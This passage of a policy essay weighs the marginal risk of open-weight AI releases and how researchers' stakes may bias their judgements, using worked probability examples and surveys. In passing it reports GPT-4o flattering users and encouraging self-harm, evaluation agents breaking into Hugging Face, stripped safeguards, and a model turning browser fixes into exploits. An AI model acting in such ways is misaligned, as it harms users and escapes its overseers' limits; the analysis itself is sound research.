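Both sides can use a small gap between closed and open models to support their case. A supporter of release can say that an open model adds little if a closed one has offered the same abilities for three months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On this view, a shorter gap is worse because it gives defenders less time.

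The disagreement is about what to compare. Two models with equal abilities can pose unequal risks, because a company can detect and block misuse of a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues rightly warn against assuming that this makes closed models safe, and Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to bypass safeguards still often succeed. A sensible comparison would measure what a determined attacker can get out of a closed model despite its safeguards, which a score on an index of ability does not show.

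### A baseline that rises with each release

Even a correct estimate of marginal risk can mislead if people look at only one release at a time. As Bengio and colleagues point out, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent a year, and each of ten successive models raises it by half a percentage point. Each developer could truthfully claim to have added little risk, but together the ten models would have raised the chance from 1 to 6 per cent.

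Moonshot used a comparison of this kind in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company defended its plan to publish the model's weights partly by saying that the model was worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed this principle, each advance by a closed model would allow more capable open models three months later, however high the total risk had become. Moonshot also based the comparison on internal tests, which outsiders couldn't check.

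Defenders of the framework can reasonably reply that it does not require this baseline. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow comparison with hypothetical alternatives, such as releasing the same model only through an API. An assessor could also compare every new model with those available on a fixed date, or set a limit on total risk and ask how much of that limit each release uses up. The objection therefore applies more to a convenient choice of baseline than to the idea of marginal risk. But the framework does not say which baseline to choose, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish.

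### Permanent releases and removable safeguards

The assumptions behind a risk assessment can later fail, but published weights stay available. Stephen Casper and 21 co-authors give an example in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

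The permanence of a release matters much less for some models than for others. If several equally capable models are already public, recalling one would achieve little. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the added risk when the model is too weak to be dangerous. The typical 8-billion-parameter model used in academic research is probably that weak, unless its developer has trained it for something harmful. Permanence matters most for the first open model to reach a new level of dangerous ability, because releasing it by mistake would make that ability available to everyone.

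A developer can reduce the chance of such a mistake by releasing a model in stages. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August and first gave the model to selected security partners. The model had scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, higher than two leading closed models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the episode "lent both sides credibility". Z.ai had shown some restraint, but it had also confirmed that the model was capable enough to need it. A delay helps only if the developer acts on what the testers find.

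Casper and colleagues accept that a determined user can remove any known safeguard from an open model, so researchers can realistically aim only to make removal harder. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused no tasks involving offensive hacking or biology with possible military or criminal uses.

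The most promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add later. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has worked well for biology in some studies, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

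Filtering training data is harder in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of K3.1 Pro's training and compared the result with a version trained on all the data. The filtered version kept most of the ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. It solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's internal test, compared with 90.5 per cent for the full version, according to Maier. The objection about safeguards is only partly answered for biology and remains strong for hacking.

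### What missing evidence can prove

The low rating for automated searches in 2024 relied partly on the absence of any known successful misuse. That absence is weaker evidence if misuse was likely to go unnoticed.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model gives attackers serious help. A year then passes with no confirmed case. If such help would have come to light within a year 80 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to

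(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5 per cent.

But if it would have come to light only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should barely move:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18 per cent.

Misuse of open-weight models is probably closer to the second case. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights or trace an incident back to its source. A victim may know that an attack happened but not learn which model the attacker used.

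Tests before release have a similar weakness. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had full access to its own model, so an academic with a downloaded copy of someone else's can seldom offer a firmer assurance.

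OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss show how hard even a careful assessment can be to interpret. The company fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that these versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. On questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting in dangerous biology, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3, according to Zhang. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

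Comparable models were already public, which suggests that gpt-oss added little, although OpenAI concluded that its release could add some new biological capability. All of these models scored close to experts, which suggests that the baseline was already worrying. Both readings are valid, but answering questions well is far from being able to make a weapon.

It was still reasonable for academics to ask for evidence. If a mere possibility of harm were enough, a government could ban almost any technology. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may act too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". But the dilemma also weakens the inference from "nobody has shown that this is dangerous" to "we should leave it alone". A government could respond to the same uncertainty by paying for better tests or requiring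 them.

### Misuse and defence since 2024

Later evidence has supported the finding that open image models carry a considerable risk. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. That figure is harder to interpret because it measures how easily people can obtain such models, not how they use them, and some of the users are safety researchers.

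The low rating for automated searches has held up less well. In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026), though this is not evidence of successful attacks. In October Epoch AI reported that its researchers had given GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had found that its closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

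These results cast doubt on the assumptions Kapoor and colleagues listed in their last step. They expected defenders to benefit from better access to their own systems. But attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and better access does not help people who have not yet updated their browsers. Their rating also covered finding flaws, not writing exploits, and they specifically warned against treating different cyber dangers as one. So the 2026 results do not prove that the 2024 rating was wrong when they made it, but they do mean that nobody should cite it as evidence about current models.

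Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used one to investigate its break-in in July, which was carried out by agents that OpenAI was running on closed models in a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident is a good argument against the idea that openness only helps attackers, but a single incident cannot show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would, at least in the short term.

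The claim that the most capable open-weight models add little cyber risk no longer has good support, though it is unclear how much they add. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Academics who value openness and study its risks

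Academics look more divided in public letters than in their research. Casper's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, as well as Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson, who had all worked on the marginal-risk framework. Their paper lists 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. The problems concern choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing models that have been tampered with, releasing models in stages, and tracing modified copies.

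The team regards wider research and less concentrated power as real benefits of open weights. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, which let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. It also says that the methods companies use to protect closed models do not reliably protect open ones. Both claims are specific enough for other researchers to check, which makes them more useful to a legislator than a general statement that openness is safe or dangerous.

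Bommasani, Casper and Sayash Kapoor were also in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as was Elizabeth Seger, who had argued in 2023 that some future models might be too dangerous to publish. Contributors did not have to agree with every sentence, but people with different views on release evidently agreed on many of the facts. They agree that nobody can recall released weights, that current safeguards can be removed, and that marginal risk is a useful idea but hard to measure. They have not settled what governments should do about open release, and Casper and colleagues deliberately left governance out of their paper.

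### Judgement calls that evidence cannot settle

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different choices about which baseline to use, who has to prove their case, how to weigh unlikely disasters and how to count the benefits to research.

Suppose a company has a model that will be useful to researchers for 24 months, and count each month of use as one unit of benefit. There is a 5 per cent chance that publishing the model will cause serious harm, which would cost 100 units. Researchers get the benefit either way. The company can publish now, or it can test for three months and publish only if the model passes. If the tests catch every dangerous model, the expected values are

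publish now: 24 − (0.05 × 100) = 19

test first: 0.95 × (24 − 3) ≈ 20.

Testing first is slightly better. The table changes the starting assumptions in several ways. Its numbers are invented, and are meant only to show how easily the answer changes.

| Assumptions | Publish now | Test first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19.0 | 20.0 | Test first |
| The chance of serious harm is 2 per cent | 22.0 | 20.6 | Publish now |
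| Half of the harm would happen anyway, through similar models | 21.5 | 20.0 | Publish now |
| Half of the harm and half of the benefit would happen anyway | 9.5 | 10.0 | Test first |
| The tests miss half of all dangerous models | 19.0 | 18.0 | Publish now |
| There is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster 100 times as costly | 9.0 | 19.9 | Test first |
| The benefit to research is twice as large | 43.0 | 39.9 | Publish now |

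The third and fourth rows concern the baseline. If similar models already exist, a new one adds less danger, but it usually adds less to research as well. Someone who subtracts what already exists from the harm but not from the benefit will favour publication too often. This mistake is easy to make because the framework of Kapoor and colleagues measures only the risk.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends on whether it is worse to publish a model wrongly or to withhold one wrongly. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to consider further measures once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk. The four professors who supported SB 1047 wanted testing to come first. Suppose wrongly publishing a model causes a loss of H and wrongly withholding it causes a loss of C. Withholding is then better when the chance of harm exceeds C ÷ (C + H). If wrongly publishing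 is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. Anyone who insists on strong evidence of danger before any restriction is implicitly treating the two errors as much closer in severity, which may be right but needs its own argument.

Small probabilities are hard to estimate and can matter a lot. In the earlier example, the worried student lowered an estimate from 5 to 2 per cent, which was enough to reverse the decision, and experts often honestly disagree by at least that much. The 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster cuts the value of publishing now by more than half, and no experiment could show whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Leaving such disasters out of the calculation, as the 2024 framework did with loss of control, has the same effect as setting their probability to zero.

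The benefits to research are just as easy to miscount. The research benefit of releasing a model is the value of the work that needs that particular model, which can be much smaller than the value of all research on open weights. Few academics could run a model as large as Kimi K3 on their own machines, so a professor who defends its release by pointing to hundreds of projects that use small Qwen models overstates what research would lose without it. Ignoring safety research understates the benefit, since studying a powerful open model may help make closed ones safer too. Academics are in a good position to judge what such research is worth, but they know its benefits from their daily work, and most know the harms of open release only from other people's reports.

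## How could a stake change a researcher's judgement of risk?

Estimating the danger of a new model takes so many judgement calls that a researcher's stake could change the estimate without anyone getting a fact wrong. A researcher can accept welcome evidence too easily, or stop searching once they have found some. A stake can also affect a whole field by influencing which questions people study, what their colleagues believe and who stays in the job. Psychologists have tested the effects on individuals in experiments. There is less evidence for the effects on groups, and most of it comes from other industries.

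### Accepting welcome evidence too easily

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed many experiments on how wishes affect beliefs and concluded that people can't simply believe what they like. They look for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, and their wishes bias that search, but they accept an unwelcome conclusion if they can't find such reasons against it.

In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Among men, consumption made no such difference. The comparison with men matters because heavy coffee drinkers may already have a better opinion of coffee, which could also explain the women's doubt. Men who drank a lot of coffee presumably shared that opinion,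 but the article didn't threaten them.

In a later experiment, Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed account of a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Readers with a reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, but they rated all of them lower.

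The same thing could happen with safety tests. Suppose two studies each ask 30 volunteers to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, half of them with an open-weight model and half with a search engine. One study finds that the model made no difference, and the other finds that it helped a great deal. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on the model might dismiss the second study because 30 people are too few, then cite the first, which has the same weakness. The objection to the sample size is valid, but the student shows bias by applying it to only one of the studies.

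Expertise may not protect researchers much from motivated reasoning, since a machine-learning professor can find a fault in almost any test. Dan Kahan, who studies how values affect people's reading of evidence, said in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to it.

### Stopping the search early

People also search their memories selectively. In experiments that Kunda describes, some students were told that introverts do better academically, and others that extraverts do. When asked to recall their own behaviour, the first group remembered more introverted episodes, and did so faster. The effect had limits, because extraverts in both groups still considered themselves more extraverted than the introverts did.

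A professor who depends on open weights might, when assessing the risk of hacking, quickly remember that Hugging Face's defenders used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in, but take longer to remember that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits. A professor who stops after the first example will give a lower estimate of the risk than one who remembers both.

Kunda acknowledged that prior beliefs could explain the results of many of these experiments. A researcher who has good reason to think open models are harmless is right to be sceptical of a surprising result, whether or not they have a stake in the matter. The few studies that tried to rule out this explanation, including the one on caffeine, still found a bias.

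A more serious problem has since emerged with Kunda's most extensive evidence, which came from experiments in which people agreed to argue for a view they did not hold and afterwards moved towards it. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) made the largest attempt to repeat this experiment across many laboratories and did not find the effect. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, some of whom worked on that attempt, conclude in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that the result raises "substantial concerns about the reliability" of the method. This weakens a large part of Kunda's case but does not directly affect the caffeine experiments, which used a different method.

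### One case file and two opposing sides

Randomly assigning people a stake better separates its effect from that of their prior beliefs. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments in which people read the same evidence after learning which side of a dispute they were on. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes one of these experiments in detail.

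The team paired 98 business students and made one member of each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports, then guessed how much a judge with the same file had awarded. They earned a reward for guessing close to the actual award of $30,560. They then had 30 minutes to agree a settlement, and each lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes that passed.

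Among pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and about a third of the pairs failed to settle. Because the roles were assigned at random, the two sides should have started with the same beliefs on average. The reward also gave them a reason to be honest, so the gap was probably more than a bargaining tactic.

Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the gap to selective evaluation of the evidence. People who learned their role before reading the file settled less often than people who learned it afterwards, which supports this explanation. Academics are usually like the first group, since they know which models their projects need before they read a safety report.

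Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the comparison between people who learned their role before reading the case file and people who learned it afterwards. Learning it first again led to fewer settlements, but the effect was much smaller than in the original experiment. When they statistically compared the original effect with no effect, most of the weight went to no effect. They still called the replication successful, partly because one-sided weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the fall in settlements. A more cautious conclusion is that a stake probably affects how people read a file, but less than the early experiments suggested.

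The participants were mostly students with little to lose, but Babcock and Loewenstein also review a study of experienced negotiators, the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides to list school districts comparable to their own. Teachers earned an average of $27,633 in the districts the unions listed and $26,922 in those the boards listed. The difference was about 2.4 per cent of a teacher's salary, while the final offers before a strike were typically only about 1 per cent apart. Neither side had anything to gain by misleading the researchers.

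Choosing a baseline for marginal risk is similar to choosing a comparable district. An academic who wants a model released may sincerely think the natural comparison is the strongest closed model, while someone who wants it withheld may just as sincerely prefer last year's open models.

### What reduces the bias

Babcock and colleagues asked the other half of their pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and 96 per cent of these pairs settled. In earlier work, the researchers had only told people about the bias, which made no difference. Those participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

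If this applies to policy advice, declaring an interest will help readers more than it helps the person who declares it. A legislator could also ask academics to set out the best evidence against their own position. Kunda reports that people made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their judgement to others, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. An expert panel could therefore tell its members at the outset that they will have to defend their estimates. Neither measure is certain to work on experts whose own research is at risk. Babcock and colleagues also admit that some of their students may have guessed what the instruction was for.

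### Research questions, colleagues and careers

A field can be biased even if all its members weigh evidence fairly. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The tobacco companies' research council spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of it paid for good science, but most went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, which gave scientists who wanted a grant a reason to study other questions.

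Something similar could happen with open models without anyone steering academics. A laboratory that depends on downloaded weights might publish ten sound papers on summarising patient notes or translating rare languages, and none on how criminals use the same models. A legislator who read all ten would learn a lot about the models' benefits without learning anything about the harm they do.

Colleagues can reinforce the imbalance. Members of a group that fine-tunes Qwen hear every week about projects that the weights made possible, but attackers do not present their work to them. A student with doubts about open release may also keep quiet if the supervisor has signed a letter in its favour. Loyalty can affect judgement even when no money is involved. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a bad-tempered football match between their universities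 and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own students did.

Abdalla and Abdalla think repeated friendly contact with technology companies makes academics more likely to adopt the companies' views. This is plausible, but they measured financial ties, not changes of opinion.

Career choices can produce the same pattern even if nobody changes their mind. A student who considers open weights dangerous may prefer not to build a thesis on them, and may later join a company that keeps its models closed. Students who see little danger have no such reason to leave, so after some years the academics who work with open models will be more favourable to release than those who left. Sponsors can speed this up by seeking out people who already agree with them. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, tobacco companies looked for scientists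 who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, funded them and publicised their work.

Testing for bias is complicated because, if academics who depend on open models are more favourable to release, their dependence may have changed their views, or their views may have led them to choose that kind of research.

### Industry sponsorship in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on how financial interests affect published research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

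| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

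The second row implies that if 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would. The last row suggests that part of the difference arises when authors write conclusions that their results do not support.

Standard checks on research methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies, for example, were no worse at assigning patients at random and were better at keeping participants from knowing which treatment they had received. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists less visible ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as the framing of the question, the analysis of the data and the choice of results to publish.

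Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's own ratings of the evidence, which were moderate quality for effectiveness and low quality for conclusions. Companies might also prefer to fund trials of products they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any distortion. The figure for harms is the closest to a judgement about a model's dangers, but it comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

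Drug-company funding is a poor comparison for open models, because a drug company can choose the researchers it pays, help to design their study and decide whether to fund them again. Alibaba doesn't choose who downloads Qwen or help to plan their experiments. It also can't take back weights that a critic has saved, so an academic can publish damaging findings about Qwen and keep using it. The academic's interest is in open weights generally, not in one supplier's reputation. This is closer to the position of the coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment, whose stake came from their own habit rather than from a sponsor.

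Bias from a free tool would be harder to detect than bias from sponsorship. Lundh and colleagues could compare sponsored studies with independent ones, but open-weight models are now so common in language processing that it would be difficult to assemble a large group of specialists with no stake in their release. Journals also commonly ask authors to declare grants and fees, but few people would think of declaring a free download.

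### Other stakes in the debate

Many academics also receive company money. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the public records of 267 computer science professors at Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58 per cent). When past jobs and support during doctoral study were included, the share rose to 84 per cent of all professors whose ties could be established.

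These figures are uncertain because 118 professors published too little about their funding. If none of them had received company grants, the share would fall from 52 to 29 per cent. All four universities are also among the richest and best connected, so the figures do not apply to academics in general.

A company grant does not show which side of the release debate a professor might favour. The companies Abdalla and Abdalla counted include publishers of open weights, such as Facebook and Alibaba, as well as OpenAI and Google, whose main products are closed. A professor with grants from both Facebook and Google could have interests on both sides of the debate.

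Joint posts create closer ties, since they can provide a salary and computing power as well as a grant. Abdalla and Abdalla mention the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets about a third of its funding from industry and has had a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia on its faculty. They note that the institute has been largely quiet about ethical problems its funders cause, though they accept there may be other reasons for this.

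Some philanthropic foundations pay for research on catastrophic risks from AI, which can give academics a stake in the opposite conclusion. A researcher who depends on these grants might struggle to renew them after finding that the danger is small. The group effects would apply here too, because the foundation chooses which questions to fund and people who are already worried are more likely to apply. Abdalla and Abdalla counted only company money, so their figures don't measure how common this stake is.

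Closed developers stand to gain customers if a rule removes free or cheap rivals. Academics who own shares in these companies or advise them benefit too. A safety researcher with special access to a closed model also gains, because their experiments become harder to match if other researchers lose access to capable open weights. Nobody knows how strongly each of these stakes affects opinion, so they can't be assumed to cancel out academics' interest in open models.

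### How far to discount an academic's opposition

A legislator who suspects a stake still has to decide how much weight an academic's view deserves. Suppose the legislator starts with no idea whether a model's risk is low or high and gives each a 50 per cent chance. An academic with no stake would oppose a restriction with probability 0.9 if the risk were low and 0.2 if it were high. If this academic opposes the restriction, the chance that the risk is low rises to

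0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82 per cent.

Now suppose that the academic needs the model for research, and would therefore oppose the restriction with probability 0.6 even if the risk were high. The same opposition raises the chance of low risk only to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

The stake makes the academic's opposition less informative, but it remains weak evidence that the risk is low.

The 0.6 need not come from biased reasoning. Some academics might correctly judge the risk to be high and still oppose the rule, because they value the research more or want to finish a project. The legislator can learn more by asking separately for the probability of a particular harm and for an opinion on the rule. Motivated reasoning could still affect the probability estimate, but how much an academic values the research should not.

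All these probabilities are invented, and tripling the 0.2 to 0.6 assumes that the stake has a strong effect. If the stake instead multiplied the 0.2 by 1.34, the ratio for favourable conclusions in the medical review, it would become about 0.27. Opposition would then raise the chance of low risk to 77 per cent, close to the 82 per cent for someone with no stake. A ratio from drug trials can't be transferred directly to opinions about AI, but the example shows that a real bias may justify giving an opinion only slightly less weight.

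### Why many signatures may add little

Suppose the legislator asks ten academics who all need the model, and all ten oppose the restriction. If they had reached their opinions independently, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would multiply, and the chance of low risk would be

0.9¹⁰ ÷ (0.9¹⁰ + 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 98 per cent.

But the ten share a stake, read the same papers and talk to each other. Suppose that, if the risk is high, there is an even chance that a shared outlook hides it from the whole field. In that case each academic opposes the rule with probability 0.9, just as if the risk were low. Otherwise they see the danger and each opposes the rule with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so one academic's opposition still gives 60 per cent. Opposition from all ten now gives only

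0.9¹⁰ ÷ (0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 67 per cent.

A thousand academics' signatures would also give 67 per cent, because more signatures can't rule out a mistake that all the signatories would make. An opinion from someone with a different stake, or a test that doesn't depend on opinion, would add more than the eleventh signature. An open letter is even weaker evidence, because it leaves out the people who declined to sign.

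### Supporting a rule that would hurt one's own work

An academic who supports a restriction despite needing the model gives the legislator more information than one who opposes it. The table uses the earlier probabilities and adds a third case, in which the stake also makes academics less willing to support a restriction when the risk is low.

| Academic | Chance of opposing if risk is low | Chance of opposing if risk is high | If they oppose, chance that risk is low | If they support, chance that risk is high |
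|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% | 89% |
| Stake matters only when risk is high | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% | 80% |
| Stake matters in both cases | 0.98 | 0.60 | 62% | 95% |

In both cases with a stake, support changes the legislator's estimate much more than opposition does. Whether that support counts for more than a neutral academic's depends on how rarely people with the stake support unnecessary rules. It counts for slightly less in the second row, where they support such rules as often as anyone else, and for more in the third row, where they almost never do.

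A researcher who makes a statement against one stake may still be serving another. Yoav Artzi's research depends on open models, yet Artzi took the safety arguments against them seriously. Such a concession would normally deserve extra weight. But Artzi also works for Google DeepMind, which has both closed and open models, so it is unclear whether the concession went against Artzi's interests overall.

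## Do academics' views on release follow their dependence?

It is hard to tell whether a stake has changed one professor's judgement, but a bias that many academics share should be visible when their opinions are compared. If dependence on open weights biases researchers, those who rely on the weights more should give lower estimates of the danger than people with similar knowledge who rely on them less. They should also oppose restrictions more often, including restrictions that would barely affect their work.

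Academics' opposition to a rule that would barely affect their own work is especially revealing. Suppose a government proposes to stop companies from publishing models with more than a trillion parameters. A doctoral student who fine-tunes models with 8 billion parameters would lose little, so protecting their thesis would give them little reason to object. A student whose need for small models has led them to see all open weights as harmless would object anyway. But an unbiased student might also object if they expected the government to lower the limit later, so a survey would need to ask respondents for their reasons.

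No published survey appears to link researchers' own compute or model use to their views on restricting release. Lee and colleagues came close in 2021 by asking respondents about both their GPUs and rewards for publishing models, but not about restrictions or misuse.

### What surveys have asked researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, University College London, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. It analyses 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. About 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector. Most agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source".

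This fits the idea that academics support what they need, but the evidence is weak. O'Donovan and colleagues do not compare academics with company researchers on this statement. Academics made up so much of the sample that agreement from two-thirds of them would have produced a majority even if everyone else had disagreed. The team also left "open-source" undefined because researchers dispute its meaning, so some respondents may have been thinking of code or training data. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* notes that the survey came before reasoning models, so respondents were judging much weaker systems than today's.

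The response rate is another reason for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 per cent, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from about 4.3 per cent of the people they invited, and those with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer.

On the questions where the team compared sectors, academics were not generally more relaxed about AI. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much about its risks. When asked for their single greatest worry, about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk, such as human extinction, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that this share was similar in academia and industry. Respondents mostly favoured open models, but their most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent. These questions covered AI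 in general, however, and a biased academic could worry about AI and still underestimate the danger of open weights.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked a question closer to the policy debate in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). In April and May 2023, they surveyed 51 experts about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. About 84 per cent agreed that these companies should not open-source powerful models unless they could show that doing so was sufficiently safe, and 14 per cent disagreed.

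The table gives average ratings for this statement and two related ones, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| What the companies should do | Company staff | Academics | Non-profits and think tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| Strongly consider offering powerful models only through an API | 1.08 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
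| Give independent researchers API access | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The academics were slightly more in favour of limits than company staff, the opposite of what the bias claim predicts if academics are the more dependent group. They were also less enthusiastic about the one practice in the table that directly helps outside researchers. But none of these differences was statistically significant. Only 11 academics and 25 company employees rated the first statement, and the standard errors imply that the true difference could be from about 0.6 points in one direction to 0.9 in the other.

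The main problem is that many academics in this field do not depend on open weights, and a larger sample of the same kind would not solve it. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues name 33 participants in *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices*, including Noah Feldman, a law professor at Harvard, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Their research could presumably continue without open models such as Qwen. The team also chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so the sample probably leaned towards those who already took the dangers seriously.

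Most researchers in one survey wanted advanced models to be open, and most experts in the other wanted companies to prove safety first. One person could hold both views, for example by thinking that most current models are safe enough to publish. More specific questions can still divide experts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a 2025 YouCongress poll in which AI experts split over banning future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. Some opponents of such a ban may doubt the danger, while others may doubt that a government could identify in advance which models to ban.

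### Dependent researchers who warn about the risks

Individual cases can at least show whether people who need open weights can acknowledge their dangers. Artzi, whose research relies on open models, compared the safeguards on closed ones to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. Artzi also criticised Hugging Face, which hosts many of the models academics use, for asking OpenAI for $100 million after the July break-in. The request looked to Artzi like a gift to the company's own platform.

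Artzi's essay shows that a researcher can depend on open models and still recognise the danger. But dependence could lower researchers' estimates of that danger on average, since someone who recognises a danger may still think it smaller than they otherwise would.

Stephen Casper and the other safety researchers who wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also need model weights for their work. They expect a good future to include both closed and open-weight models, but they are unsure how well any safeguards for open weights will work. They warn against "openness washing" and "safety washing", in which a company claims credit for openness or safety it hasn't delivered.

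This position is balanced, but it also suits the researchers' interests. Research on managing the risks of open weights depends on companies continuing to publish models, and it attracts more funding if the risks are serious. A safety researcher could hold these views because of the evidence, their own stake in the research, or both.

It is harder to find academics who clearly depend on open weights and want the law to stop companies from publishing them. Bengio, Russell and Hinton supported SB 1047, but the bill did not forbid publication. There may be few such academics, or they may prefer not to argue publicly against something their colleagues and students need.

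### Companies that have plenty of compute

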